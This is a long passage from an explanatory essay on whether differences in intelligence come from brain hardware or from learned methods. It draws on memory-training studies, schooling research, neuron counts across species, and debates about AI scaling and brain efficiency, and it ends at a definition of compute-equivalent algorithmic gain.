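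Steeper impulses are better hardware, like a chip with a higher clock speed, rather than a better method. Some of the other findings are harder to classify. Longer dendrites have room for more connections, and separate branches may process signals independently, so one large neuron might do the work of several small ones. Sparse wiring is an arrangement, but if it helps by reducing noise, it would act much like more reliable parts. The evidence for better arrangement is weak, since one of the two findings of that kind is small and the other disappeared in larger samples.

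### What the unexplained part could be

In large samples of adults of all ages, the connection scores and the combined structural measures from UK Biobank each explain less than 10 percent of the variance in intelligence. These percentages cannot simply be added, because many of the measures overlap, as streamline counts and brain volume do. More than 90 percent therefore remains unexplained. If the 20 percent figure for resting connections holds up, 80 percent would remain, and the IQs of people with identical predicted scores would still have a standard deviation of 13.4 points (15 × √0.80), compared with 15 in the whole population.

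Some of this remainder is error in the tests, such as UK Biobank's short ones, and no brain measure could predict that error. Much of the rest, though apparently not due to size or energy, could still come from hardware that scanners cannot detect rather than from better algorithms. A typical diffusion scan averages over cubes of tissue two millimeters wide, each of which can hold more than 100,000 neurons. Such a scan would not directly show steep impulses, efficient mitochondria or a low load of harmful mutations.

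An indirect measure can also make an important cause look trivial. Suppose the reliability of neurons has a correlation of 0.5 with IQ, and so explains 25 percent of the variance. Suppose also that a scan measure has a correlation of only 0.3 with reliability and is related to IQ in no other way. Its correlation with IQ would then be 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so it would explain about 2 percent of the variance. Researchers would count the other 23 percent as unexplained, although all of it came from differences in neuron reliability.

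A physical difference between two brains may also reflect a difference in algorithms. A learned method has to be stored physically, presumably in the strengths of connections between neurons, just as a program is stored as electric charges in a computer's memory. Even a scan that found every relevant difference would not show which ones a person was born with and which came from learning. To separate the two, researchers need to change a person's methods while the brain stays largely the same, as teaching and practice do.

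## How much can learning change ability in the same brain?

Comparing the same person before and after they learn a better method removes differences in genes and brain size. Such learning is the closest human counterpart to running better software on the same computer.

### From 7 digits to 80

Most people can repeat about seven random digits in order after hearing them. *Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980) describes a student, SF, who raised his limit from 7 digits to about 80. His memory and intelligence were average for a college student. He practiced for about 250 hours over two years, while an experimenter read him digits at one per second.

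For the first four days SF silently repeated the digits to himself, as most people do. On the fourth he explained at length that he had reached his limit. On the fifth his score jumped. He was a good long-distance runner and had started to treat groups of digits as race times. His eventual method had four steps:

1. He held the latest three or four digits in mind as sounds.
2. He matched them to something he already knew. For example, 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. If a group could not be a race time, he usually made it an age, so 896 became a man of 89.6.
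3. He linked the group to a position in a structure he had memorized, such as the second place in the first set of four groups.
4. To recall the digits, he went through the positions in order. Each position brought back a race time or an age, which gave him the digits.

Grouping alone would have taken SF to about 16 digits, because people can reliably keep only three or four items in order and each of his groups contained up to four digits. The third step removed this limit by storing the order of the groups in long-term memory, which eventually let him recall 80 digits as 22 groups. He got stuck at about 18 digits until he began arranging his groups into larger sets, and again later until he added another level.

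Chase and Ericsson tested whether the race times were responsible. When they chose digits that could not be race times, SF's average fell by about 20 percent, even though he found ways to convert some of them. When every group could be a race time, his average rose by 27 percent. After three months of practice he could still repeat only about six consonants, so his short-term memory had not grown.

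The researchers taught SF's method to a second runner, who was slightly ahead of SF's pace after about 75 hours. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* describes a later experiment in which two people with average memories learned to reproduce strings of 80 to 90 digits by turning them into historical dates or objects.

Nobody measured SF's energy use. But hard thinking raises the brain's power use by only about 5 percent, so extra power could hardly explain a tenfold improvement. Practice may even reduce energy use, since the brain's glucose use fell after people practiced Tetris.

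### Memory palaces, abacuses and chess

Memory champions mostly use the method of loci, or "memory palace". They picture each item at a landmark along a familiar route, then recall the items by mentally retracing the route. Neuroscience News' *Memory Brain Hack* reports a 2017 experiment in which Martin Dresler and colleagues tested how well ordinary people could learn this method. They divided 51 people into three groups and asked them to memorize 72 words, then tested them again six weeks later. On the first test, the groups averaged 26 to 30 words. One group then practiced the method of loci for half an hour a day over 40 days and recalled 35 more words on the second test. A group that trained short-term memory instead gained 11 words, and a group with no training gained 7, presumably from having taken the test before.

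Champions recalled almost 71 of the 72 words, according to *Memorization tool bulks up brain's internal connections, scientists say* (Goldman, 2017). The trainees reached 62 after about 20 hours of training, which closed most of the gap on this test. The test understates the champions' lead, because nobody can score above 72. Four months later, without further training, the trainees still recalled 22 more words than at the start.

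Dresler found no differences in brain anatomy between champions and other people. But *Hippocampal–caudate nucleus interactions support exceptional memory performance* reports that the hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation, was larger in 23 leading memory athletes than in similar people without the training. The athletes may have started with larger hippocampi or developed them through years of practice. Either way, Dresler's trainees improved greatly within six weeks.

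Shorter or less intensive training seems to help less. Ondřej (2025), in *The method of loci in the context of psychological research*, pooled experiments on adults and found that people who used the method did 0.88 standard deviations better than those who simply repeated the items. He rates the evidence as low-quality, mainly because many experiments had a high risk of bias.

In mental abacus calculation, people use a picture instead of spoken numbers. On a common type of abacus, each column shows one digit with one bead worth five and four worth one each. To add 8 to 7, the user takes away 2 and adds a bead in the tens column, which leaves 15. After enough practice, the user can imagine the beads instead of moving them, and the imagined beads show the running total. *Reducing Individual Variation for fMRI Studies in Children* describes 16 children, aged about eight, who could calculate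 this way after a year of training. The review *Cognitive training using the abacus* covers six studies of children and lists five articles that found better arithmetic after such training.

Chess players also learn to group information. Chase and Ericsson note that after seeing a position from a game for five seconds, a master can reproduce almost the whole board, while a novice remembers three or four pieces. The usual explanation is that the master sees a few familiar clusters, or chunks, while the novice sees separate pieces. In *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015) found that stronger players' largest chunks contained more pieces.

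If masters simply had better memories, they should remember shuffled positions as well as real ones. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) found only a moderate correlation, across several fields, between expertise and memory for random material. The chunk theory predicts that experts will keep a small advantage, because some familiar clusters appear by chance even on a shuffled board. Recognizing clusters probably also helps players find good moves, which would partly explain why strong players need to consider so few positions.

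### Why the gains stay narrow

SF's method relied on his knowledge of race times, so it didn't help him with consonants. Goldman reports that memory champions told the Stanford researchers their skill doesn't carry over to daily life, and that they lose their car keys as often as anyone else.

Psychologists had more hope for training working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate several pieces of information at once. Reasoning depends on this ability, so a larger working memory might improve performance on many tasks. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* cites a meta-analysis of 87 studies that tested this. Compared with people who did some other activity, trainees improved by about 0.8 standard deviations (12 points on a scale like that of IQ) on the tasks they had practiced or very similar ones, and by 0.3 (4.5 points) on other tests of working memory. On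 tests of reading, arithmetic, and verbal and nonverbal ability, the average gain was less than 0.1 (1.5 points).

Training in these studies often lasted only about 10 hours, and longer training might achieve more. But a six-week trial, *Working memory training in healthy young adults*, found no convincing gains even on other tests of working memory. Its trainees did no better on a standard intelligence test than people who practiced a different skill or did no training.

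The choice of comparison group explains many of the more hopeful results. People who know they have had training may expect to improve and try harder on the second test. *Adaptive working memory training does not produce transfer effects* reports that meta-analyses usually find no gains on distant tasks when they take the type of comparison group into account. According to *Cognitive Training*, such gains are also close to zero for video games and music lessons. There are too few good studies of chess lessons to be sure.

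Abacus training might be a partial exception. *Visuospatial working memory of abacus trained and untrained children* (Ansah, Nyarko and colleagues, 2025) found that 90 children who took abacus lessons improved their memory for visual and spatial information compared with 100 who took no lessons. The study was not randomized, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The lessons also teach a similar skill, which is remembering the positions of beads.

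### A year of school

School trains many skills over many years, so it has a better chance of raising general ability. Able students tend to stay in school longer, so simply comparing people with more and less schooling can't measure its effect. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) pooled data on more than 600,000 people from three kinds of study designed to avoid this problem.

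| Who is compared | Gain per extra year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People with the same early test scores but different amounts of later schooling | 1.2 IQ points | The early tests measure ability imperfectly |
| People who did and did not have to stay longer because of a change in the law | 2.1 IQ points | The result applies mainly to those who would have left early |
| Children of nearly the same age in different school years | 5.2 IQ points | No study followed the children into adulthood |

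The second kind of study is the most useful for judging lasting effects. For example, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine at different times in different places. One analysis compared young men's scores when they entered military service and estimated a gain of 3.7 points per extra year of schooling. Across studies of this kind, the gain did not shrink with age, even among people tested at about 70.

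Later research has supported the effect of basic schooling but cast doubt on the effect of higher education. Early tests measure ability imperfectly, so if two people get the same score, the one who later goes to university was probably already more able. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* finds that the estimated benefit of higher education shrinks after allowing for this measurement error. Genetic evidence in *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* suggests that a year of education raises intelligence by 0.16 standard deviations, or 2.4 IQ points, and that higher intelligence also leads people to stay in education longer.

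IQ can rise without a rise in *g*. A student who learns more words will do better on a vocabulary test, and so get a higher IQ, without becoming better at anything else. If schooling raises *g*, scores should rise on all the tests, and most on the tests most closely related to *g*.

Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, looked for this pattern in 1,091 Scots, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at age 11. At about 70 they took ten tests, including the original one. The researchers compared three statistical models, in which schooling affected only *g*, both *g* and particular skills, or only particular skills. The last model fitted best. In it, longer schooling went with higher scores on seven of the tests, but not on the other three, which measured short-term and working memory.

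This is reasonable evidence that schooling mainly teaches skills, though it isn't conclusive. All three models fitted the data well, and most participants had spent similar amounts of time in school. Any effect on *g* could also have faded by age 70. *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) reports that more schooling did improve working memory, reasoning and knowledge among 6,567 children aged 9 to 11. Most of the studies that Ritchie and Tucker-Drob pooled used separate tests and did not estimate *g*, so they can't show whether schooling raises it.

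### Rising scores across generations

Average test scores rose by about three IQ points per decade during the last century, a trend called the Flynn effect. Over a hundred years that comes to about 30 points, or two standard deviations. The rise has since slowed or reversed in some places. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites a review that found falling scores in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012.

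Genetic change is too slow to explain most of the rise. At three points per decade, scores rise by about 8.4 points in a generation of 28 years. If half of any advantage in parents' IQ passes genetically to their children, parents would have to average about 17 points above their generation's average (8.4 / 0.5), roughly as if only the top third of people had children. Some researchers have suggested that marriages between people from less similar populations also raised scores, but this would not easily explain why scores later fell.

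Larger brains cannot explain much of the rise either. At 3.6 IQ points per standard deviation of brain volume, a rise of 30 points would require brains to grow by more than eight standard deviations, or nearly 80 percent. Even with Gignac and Bates's higher estimate of the correlation, brains would have to grow by almost half.

That leaves changes in people's surroundings, but these could have improved the brain's hardware as well as its methods. Better nutrition, fewer infections and less lead in the blood could all make neurons work better without making the brain much larger. Longer schooling, new technology and familiarity with tests would mostly improve methods. *Family-level intelligence and maternal health* cites studies suggesting that the rise occurs largely between families rather than within them. This fits causes that family members share, including both diet and parents' education.

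A rise in scores also may not mean an equal rise in ability. Taken literally, a 30-point rise would mean that the average person a century ago had an IQ of 70 by today's standards. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* repeats other researchers' warning that younger generations do better on the tests without necessarily being smarter in practice. Ritchie and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the gains tended to be larger on tests less closely related to *g*. That pattern would make sense if longer schooling caused part of the rise.

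### Gaps between people with similar schooling

In the Scottish sample, schooling had a standard deviation of only 1.1 years. If each extra year adds 2.1 IQ points, differences in schooling would produce a standard deviation of about 2.3 points and account for between 2 and 3 percent of the variance in IQ. Giving everyone the same number of years would reduce the standard deviation of IQ only from 15 to about 14.8.

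Where schooling varies more, it could explain much more of the difference in scores. With a standard deviation of 3.6 years, as in the genetic study, the same calculation gives 7.6 points, or about a quarter of the variance. This assumes that every year of schooling adds as much as the one before, which Ritchie and Tucker-Drob say no rigorous study has tested.

People with the same schooling can still end up using different methods. SF worked out how to remember digits as race times without a teacher, while another participant practiced the same task for a couple of weeks, never found a comparable method and hardly improved. Some children may also discover better ways to organize a problem or check their work without anyone noticing. In particular skills, such as memorizing digits or playing chess, learned methods can account for very large gaps even between people who went to the same school.

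Differences in learned methods probably account for much less of the gap in *g*. No training program has reliably produced a large, general improvement. Among the Scots, scores at age 11, when they had all had similar amounts of schooling, explained about half of the variance in *g* at age 70. Later schooling explained about 2 percent at most. Judd and colleagues found that schooling did not change the gaps associated with children's genes and family backgrounds. Differences in methods learned before age 11 could still contribute, since neither study measured them.

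People may also differ in methods because some learn faster than others. A better method would then be the immediate cause of someone's advantage, but we would still have to explain why that person learned it so easily. Many adults could probably learn to divide large numbers in their heads with enough practice, but learned methods alone do not explain how von Neumann could divide eight-digit numbers by the age of six.

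## Do the gaps show that organization matters more than added power?

Energy use and brain volume may matter a lot for intelligence even though they explain little of the difference in ability between people. A cause can have a large effect and still explain none of the differences within a group if everyone in the group has about the same amount of it.

### The same engine in every car

If every car in a race has the same engine, the differences in speed must come from something else, such as the tires or the driver. A larger engine would still make any of the cars faster. This is an extreme case of range restriction, in which a correlation weakens because one of the two quantities hardly varies.

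The share of the variance in speed that engines explain is:

share explained = (*b* × *s*)² / ((*b* × *s*)² + *t*²)

Here *b* is the speed gained per extra horsepower, *s* is the standard deviation of horsepower among the cars, and *t* is the standard deviation in speed due to everything else. Suppose each horsepower adds 1 kilometer per hour and *t* is 20. Horsepower then explains 1 percent of the variance in speed in a race where its standard deviation is 2, and 80 percent in a race where its standard deviation is 40, even though an extra horsepower adds the same speed in both races.

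Brain volume explains only about 6 percent of the variance in IQ, but we can't conclude from this that doubling a brain's volume would achieve little. People's brains differ so little in size that doubling one would mean adding about 10.5 standard deviations. If the relationship stayed linear, that would raise IQ by 38 points at 3.6 points per standard deviation, or by 28 points at the lower figure of 2.7 from comparisons of siblings. The relationship is unlikely to stay linear so far beyond the data.

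Energy use varies more, with lasting differences of perhaps 14 to 21 percent between people. That may still be too little to reveal an effect on intelligence. At 73 Elo points per doubling of compute, a chess program with 20 percent more compute gains about 19 points (73 × log₂ 1.2), which would be hard to notice among players whose ratings differ by hundreds. A thousand times the compute would add about 730 points.

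People may differ more in their number of neurons than in brain volume. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies of the cortex, which found from 10 to 25 billion neurons, from 14.7 to 32 billion, and from 7.2 to 14.4 billion. In each study the highest count was at least twice the lowest. However, the studies' averages also range from 10.2 to 21 billion, so some of the variation may come from how the neurons were counted. If neuron counts vary this much, they could account for part of the gap in ability that brain volume does not explain.

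### Where brain hardware varies widely

Species differ in brain hardware by factors of hundreds or thousands. In *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, Herculano-Houzel (2011) compared six species whose neurons her group had counted. The group breaks up brain tissue in detergent until only the cell nuclei remain, counts a stained sample under a microscope, and works out what share of the nuclei came from neurons. Herculano-Houzel calculated glucose use per neuron by multiplying each brain's mass by its published glucose use per gram and dividing by its number of neurons.

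The table converts her glucose figures into watts, assuming that the brain burns the glucose fully.

| Species | Neurons | Brain power | Power per billion neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 71 million | 0.017 watts | 0.24 watts |
| Rat | 200 million | 0.057 watts | 0.29 watts |
| Squirrel | 472 million | 0.16 watts | 0.33 watts |
| Macaque | 6.4 billion | 1.5 watts | 0.23 watts |
| Baboon | 10.9 billion | 3.1 watts | 0.28 watts |
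| Human | 86 billion | 22 watts | 0.25 watts |

The human figure is higher than the 16 to 17 watts in the studies described earlier because Herculano-Houzel used a heavier brain and a higher rate per gram. The number of neurons rises 1,213-fold from mouse to human, while energy per neuron varies only 1.4-fold across species and shows no trend with brain size. So if one mammal has twice as many neurons as another, its brain uses about twice as much power.

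This seems to conflict with an older finding, summarized in *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, that a brain 100 times larger uses only about 50 times more energy. Herculano-Houzel's explanation is that larger brains often have fewer neurons per gram.

The constant figure for energy use per neuron is an average over very different cells. A neuron in the cortex uses about 17 times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, but the average stays constant because most mammals have similar proportions of the two kinds of neuron. According to *Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains*, glucose use per synapse (a connection between neurons) could be five or six times lower in monkeys and humans than in rats and cats. Each neuron in a large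 primate brain may therefore support more connections on the same energy.

Primates with more neural hardware tend to have greater cognitive ability. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* reports that the best predictors of primates' cognitive abilities are absolute brain size and the relative size of the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex. Brain size relative to body size is a weaker predictor. This fits the idea that the number of neurons matters, because larger primate brains have almost proportionally more of them.

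The comparison is hard to interpret, though. Body size alone accounts for more than 90 percent of the variation in brain size between primates, according to *Whatever you want*, a paper on how often studies of primate brain evolution give inconsistent results. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* adds that running a larger body takes more of the brain's capacity. If two species have brains of the same size, the smaller-bodied one should therefore have more capacity left for other things.

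Human ancestors provide another test. Herculano-Houzel estimates that an orangutan's brain, which is about a third the size of a human's, needs about 180 kilocalories a day. An ancestor with a similar brain would have needed another 180 kilocalories a day to double its neurons. Orangutans already spend four to five hours a day feeding and still lose weight when fruit is scarce. Herculano-Houzel suggests that cooking allowed the number of neurons to nearly double between *Homo erectus* and modern humans, because cooked food is faster to eat and provides more energy.

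Evolution would be unlikely to favor an organ that uses so much energy unless it helped its owners survive or reproduce. The roughly threefold growth of the brain is therefore good evidence that extra hardware was useful. The need for more food may also explain why the brain stopped growing, even if more neurons would have made people cleverer.

But humans gained language as well as larger brains, and one participant in the discussion under *Brain Efficiency* argues that language was the decisive step because it let knowledge accumulate over generations instead of being lost when each individual died. Much of the gap between what humans and chimpanzees achieve may come from that accumulated knowledge, although a larger brain may have been necessary for language.

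### Elephants, whales and crows

A cow's brain is more than 100 times larger than a mouse's, yet the cow is no cleverer, according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*. In most mammals, neurons get larger as the brain grows, so they are further apart and need longer connections. Signals then take longer to arrive unless the axons become thicker. Doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes signals only about 40 percent faster. A rodent with 100 billion neurons would need a 45-kilogram brain. Primates avoid much of this problem because most of their neurons stay small.

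Elephants are the best-known counterexample to the idea that more hardware means more intelligence. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that the brain of one adult male African elephant weighed 4.6 kilograms and had 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human brain. Yet elephants do worse than chimpanzees at using tools and recognizing themselves in mirrors, as *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* notes.

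The location of the elephant's neurons may explain this. The cerebellum held 97.5 percent of them, perhaps to control the trunk or process very low-pitched calls. The cortex had twice the mass of a human's but only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with about 16 billion in humans. If each cortical neuron uses as much energy as in other mammals, the elephant's cortex runs on about a third of the power of ours. The elephant is therefore evidence against using brain mass or total neuron count to measure intelligence, but not against using the number of neurons in the cortex.

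*Brain Efficiency* reports that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, compared with 20 billion in humans. Whales have no hands and are difficult to test, so people may underestimate their intelligence. But nobody has seen whales do anything like mathematics, so either the arrangement of those neurons or the whales' way of life must matter a great deal.

Crows and parrots, by contrast, have brains that weigh only 10 to 20 grams, but they can compete cognitively with chimpanzees, whose brains weigh about 400 grams, according to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Clever birds have cheap neurons* (2022). *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result.

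Birds fit many neurons into these small brains. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016) found that parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. *Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons* (Lewis, 2016) reports counts of up to 3.14 billion in parrots and 2.17 billion in songbirds for the region responsible for complex learning. Both figures exceed the 1.7 billion in a macaque's cortex.

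Bird neurons also use little energy. In *Avian neurons consume three times less glucose than mammalian neurons*, von Eugen, Endepols and colleagues (2022) scanned pigeons' brains and found that each neuron used about a third as much glucose as the average mammalian neuron. Per gram, the pigeon's brain used slightly less glucose than a human's. At the pigeon's rate, a 15-gram crow brain would run on about 0.2 watts. A chimpanzee's brain would use about 6 watts at the human rate per gram, or 30 times as much.

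This estimate assumes that crows have the same metabolism as pigeons, and a few laboratory tests can't show that crows equal chimpanzees in every ability. Still, the comparison is stronger evidence than any between people that similar abilities can require very different amounts of power. It is mainly evidence for better hardware, though, because small, densely packed neurons that use little energy are more like efficient chips than like a better algorithm.

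### Better designs or fewer faults?

Species' brains differ in design, but human brains may differ mainly in how well they carry out the same design. Grace used this distinction to answer the claim that AI will cross the range of human intelligence very quickly because human brains are so alike.

She uses rocket cars as a comparison. A rocket car with a broken fuel tank may be no faster than one you are building at home, but it needs only a repair, while yours might need two centuries of engineering. Similarly, a poorly performing AI system and a person with a severe cognitive impairment could get the same test score but not be equally easy to improve.

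Grace adds a deliberately absurd example to show that two brains can look alike and still differ in ways that matter greatly. A dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one, but when AI passed the level of a dead human long ago, this did not mean that it was about to pass the level of a living one. A reader objected that a dead brain lacks the most important thing, electrical activity. Grace agreed that this difference was important.

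She also argues that we should expect people to differ in intelligence however hard it is to design a better brain. Every generation brings new harmful mutations, and natural selection gradually removes them. The number of harmful variants that people carry, their mutation load, settles where these two processes balance:

average number per person = *U* / *s*

In this simple model, *U* is the average number of new harmful variants in each child, and *s* is the fraction by which each variant reduces the number of surviving offspring. With invented values of 2 for *U* and 1 percent for *s*, the average person carries 200 of these variants. The number varies by chance from person to person, with a standard deviation of about 14 (√200). If each variant lowered IQ by one point, they alone would produce almost the whole human spread in IQ.

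This calculation does not include the difficulty of designing a better brain. So if mutation load causes most of the spread, we can learn almost nothing about that difficulty from the spread. Grace allows one exception, which would apply if the harm from a typical mutation reflected how hard it was to design an equally large improvement.

### Faults and settings

Grace presented mutation load as a possible explanation that deserves a fair amount of weight, but did not claim to have shown that it causes most of the differences. The bell curve of IQ scores can't confirm or rule out this explanation, because many small genetic effects produce such a curve whether or not the variants are harmful.

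Common genetic variants also contribute to the differences. Researchers have identified hundreds that are associated with IQ, each with a tiny effect. When two versions of a gene are both widespread, it is misleading to call one broken, because each may have advantages. For example, a version that slightly lowers test scores might protect against a disease.

So people probably differ both in faults and in settings. Settings give the argument from human differences somewhat more support, since developers can also adjust an AI system's settings. But we can't learn from human genes how far an AI system's current settings are from the best ones.

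### What the best human proves

Even if Grace's argument is right, the most able people show what the common human design can do with roughly ordinary brain energy use, whatever made them exceptional. If most people fall short because of faults, then average performance is well below what the design allows. Grace thinks that AI far beyond human abilities is likely. She disputes only what we can infer from human differences about how quickly it will arrive.

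Anyone who could copy the human brain in detail could put this to practical use by starting with an average brain and looking for the faults. For someone building a different kind of system, it proves that a certain level of performance is physically possible but doesn't show how to reach it.

One reader suggested that computers might quickly become better versions of a single design, and that a design may allow a wider range of intelligence than the human range. Grace replied that a broken object is easy to improve when you already have a good design for it, but the best AI at any time is the best that people have managed to design. With so much effort going into the field, it would be strange if developers had an excellent design but only broken copies of it.

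That is a reasonable presumption, but not a proof. Developers can have a good design without knowing it if they have trained it badly or chosen poor settings. Differences between people are little help in finding out whether this has happened, because it is a question about AI systems.

Another reader thought that chimpanzees were already close to humans, so AI might need only one major insight. Grace answered that the gap between the best chimpanzee and the best human, unlike the gap between two people, probably reflects improvements in design. Comparisons between species are therefore the better guide to what design can achieve. But human ancestors also gained neurons and power as their brains improved in other ways, so these comparisons aren't evidence for organization alone.

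### Von Neumann and the near-optimal brain

If the brain were already close to the best possible machine for its power, there would be little room for better organization. Jacob Cannell defends a version of this view in *Brain Efficiency*. He estimates that the brain has about a billion meters of wiring, or 10¹⁸ nanometers, which carries about 10 bits per second. At a minimum of 10⁻¹⁹ joules to move one bit one nanometer:

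10¹⁸ × 10 × 10⁻¹⁹ = 1 watt

Cannell estimates a similar minimum for the work done at synapses. Since he puts the brain's actual power at about 10 watts, he concludes that the brain is within roughly a factor of ten of the physical limit for its size. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes this analysis.

Cannell also argues that the brain's circuits are efficient. People can recognize what they see in a tenth of a second to a second, and each step takes about 10 milliseconds, so the brain needs only 10 to 100 steps in a row. Artificial networks trained on images developed features in their early layers similar to the brain's, which he takes as a sign that evolution had found a good solution. A reader objected that brains and today's artificial networks could both be inefficient by several orders of magnitude.

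Another commenter offered von Neumann as a counterexample, arguing that people like him show a human brain can be orders of magnitude more productive without using much more energy. The commenter also doubted that humans are anywhere near the limits of biology. On this view, we are merely the first species clever enough to build a technological civilization, and so perhaps the least intelligent that could.

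Cannell replied that he had called the brain near-optimal by particular measures, not optimal in general. He had mentioned von Neumann as an example of a brain that had learned unusually efficient circuits for arithmetic, a skill evolution did not select for. He denied that von Neumann was evidence of a brain orders of magnitude more productive. He agreed that being the first species to develop technology is little evidence of where biological limits lie, but he thought those limits should be calculated from physics.

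The two were partly talking about different things. Cannell calculated the energy each operation uses, while the commenter was concerned with how much someone achieves with those operations. In his footnotes, Cannell excludes the methods people learn, such as ways of discovering physical theories, and concedes that the brain is probably very inefficient at tasks such as multiplying large numbers. So even if he is right about energy, better methods could make a brain far more capable.

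But Cannell was right to resist describing the gap as "orders of magnitude". A small advantage can decide who solves a problem first, so von Neumann's published work may have been worth hundreds of times an ordinary mathematician's without requiring hundreds of times as much mental work.

*The Limits of Intelligence*, an article in Scientific American, describes another physical limit, on how thin axons can be. Nerve impulses depend on tiny channels that sometimes open by accident. In an axon thinner than about 150 to 200 nanometers, a single accidental opening can set off a false signal. The thinnest axons in the brain are already close to this limit, which is a good reason to doubt that evolution could shrink them much further. In a LessWrong discussion with the same title, one reader asked why this reasoning would not apply to a chimpanzee. Chimpanzee neurons are subject to the same physics,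 yet a larger primate brain turned out to be capable of much more.

### One person among billions

Von Neumann became a standard example because he was among the most impressive of billions of people, so his abilities are evidence about the extreme edge of human variation rather than the effect of a typical small change.

A simple model shows how such a person could arise without any special design. Suppose ability depended on 1,000 equally important genetic variants, and everyone had an even chance of inheriting the better version of each. The average person would have 500 better versions, with a standard deviation of about 16. The luckiest of ten billion people would have about 600. That person would be far ahead of everyone they met, but would still have the worse version of 400 variants. Real genes are more complicated, and their effects may stop adding up at such extremes, but the best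 person so far could still be far below the best that the human design allows.

Under the model, someone who changed the variants at random would need billions of attempts to get a similar result, so the example does not suggest that improvement is easy. AI developers have an advantage because they can search deliberately and keep whatever works. They can also copy a finished system exactly, whereas human reproduction breaks up a lucky combination of genes in the next generation. Another reader in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that even if nothing could ever be smarter than von Neumann, a few million copies of him would transform civilization.

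Choosing people by their achievements also makes us overestimate their ability. If achievement and ability both followed bell curves and had a correlation of 0.5, someone six standard deviations above average in achievement would have an expected ability only three standard deviations above average. The rest of their achievement would come from effort, opportunity and luck. Stories of von Neumann's childhood calculations suggest that his ability really was exceptional, but we can't use them to measure how exceptional.

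### Which conclusions survive

The gaps between people show that a brain using an ordinary amount of power can perform much better than average. This holds whether the most able people have fewer faults, better settings, more neurons or better methods. Elephants show that extra brain tissue is not enough for intelligence, and crows show that a brain can do a lot with very little power.

The gaps do not show that organization matters more than power. The two probably work together, as Yudkowsky suggests for hardware and algorithms. If capability were one multiplied by the other, doubling either would have the same effect, and whichever varied more within a group would explain more of the group's differences. Power varies by tens of percent among people, so it can't explain much of the difference between them. It varies more than a thousandfold between mice and humans, so it may explain a great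 deal there.

The gaps also don't show that large improvements are easy to find. A fault can quickly ruin a good design, but removing it only restores what the design could already do. To go beyond the current design, an AI developer needs new ideas, and we can't estimate from human differences how many it will take or how soon they will come.

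## How far can AI improve on fixed hardware?

In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued that energy use would keep computers from rivaling the human mind for a long time. He estimated that a computer with the storage and processing capacity of a mind would need more than 10 terawatts, within a factor of two of all the power humanity uses. By his estimate, the brain uses about 10 watts, a factor of 10¹² less. Closing that gap would take 40 doublings in efficiency, or 120 years at one doubling every three years.

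Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, disputed both the numbers and the reasoning. Computers then in use spent about 25 nanojoules per operation on average, so 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, more than most estimates for the brain. The best graphics cards already used about 0.04 nanojoules per operation, so they would need 16 gigawatts for the same amount of computing. Efficiency had also been doubling about every 1.6 years rather than every three, which would shorten Krauss's 120 years to about 63.

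### What a low-power brain proves

Krauss also assumed that a machine has to do as much processing as a brain to get the same result. Sandberg thinks this is a mistake, because the same task can be done at different levels of representation. A computer can sort a list of a thousand items in microseconds, while a person needs about an hour. The computer stores each item in a few bits and compares the items directly. The person has to turn each item into a thought, which involves huge numbers of neurons, and can compare only a few at a time.

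A brain running at 16 watts uses about 58,000 joules in that hour, although it would have used nearly all of that energy anyway. A 100-watt processor that finishes in 100 microseconds uses a hundredth of a joule. Neurons could probably sort a list quickly too if someone wired them to do it, but people can't directly access their own circuits.

Even when the goal is to imitate the brain, the amount of computing needed depends on the level of detail. A detailed simulation of the electrical currents in a neuron takes about 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond, while a simplified model takes 13. If the simplified model captures everything that matters for thinking, it does the same job with about 1% of the computing.

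Sandberg concludes that the brain shows only that a system can think at human level on about 20 watts. An AI system might need far less power if human thinking is a roundabout way to solve the problem, or far more if engineers never find methods as good as the brain's. Physics sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase a bit of information, the Landauer limit, but this doesn't narrow the range much. If each nerve impulse erases about one bit, the minimum for the whole brain is less than a billionth of a watt.

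Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) argue in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* that "intelligence per watt" figures are meaningful only if one states which test was used and which energy was counted. For example, counting only the electricity an AI system uses to answer a question leaves out the electricity used to train it. The 20-watt figure for the brain similarly leaves out the energy the brain used during childhood. A brain running at 16 watts for 20 years uses about 2,800 kilowatt-hours.

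### How to measure a better method

Researchers can't double a person's neurons and keep everything else the same. With AI, they can train one design with different amounts of compute, or two designs with the same amount, to separate the effect of methods from that of hardware.

The usual measure of algorithmic progress is the compute-equivalent gain:

gain = compute the old method needs / compute the new method needs, for the same performance

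If a new method needs a tenth of the compute to reach the same performance, the gain is 10.

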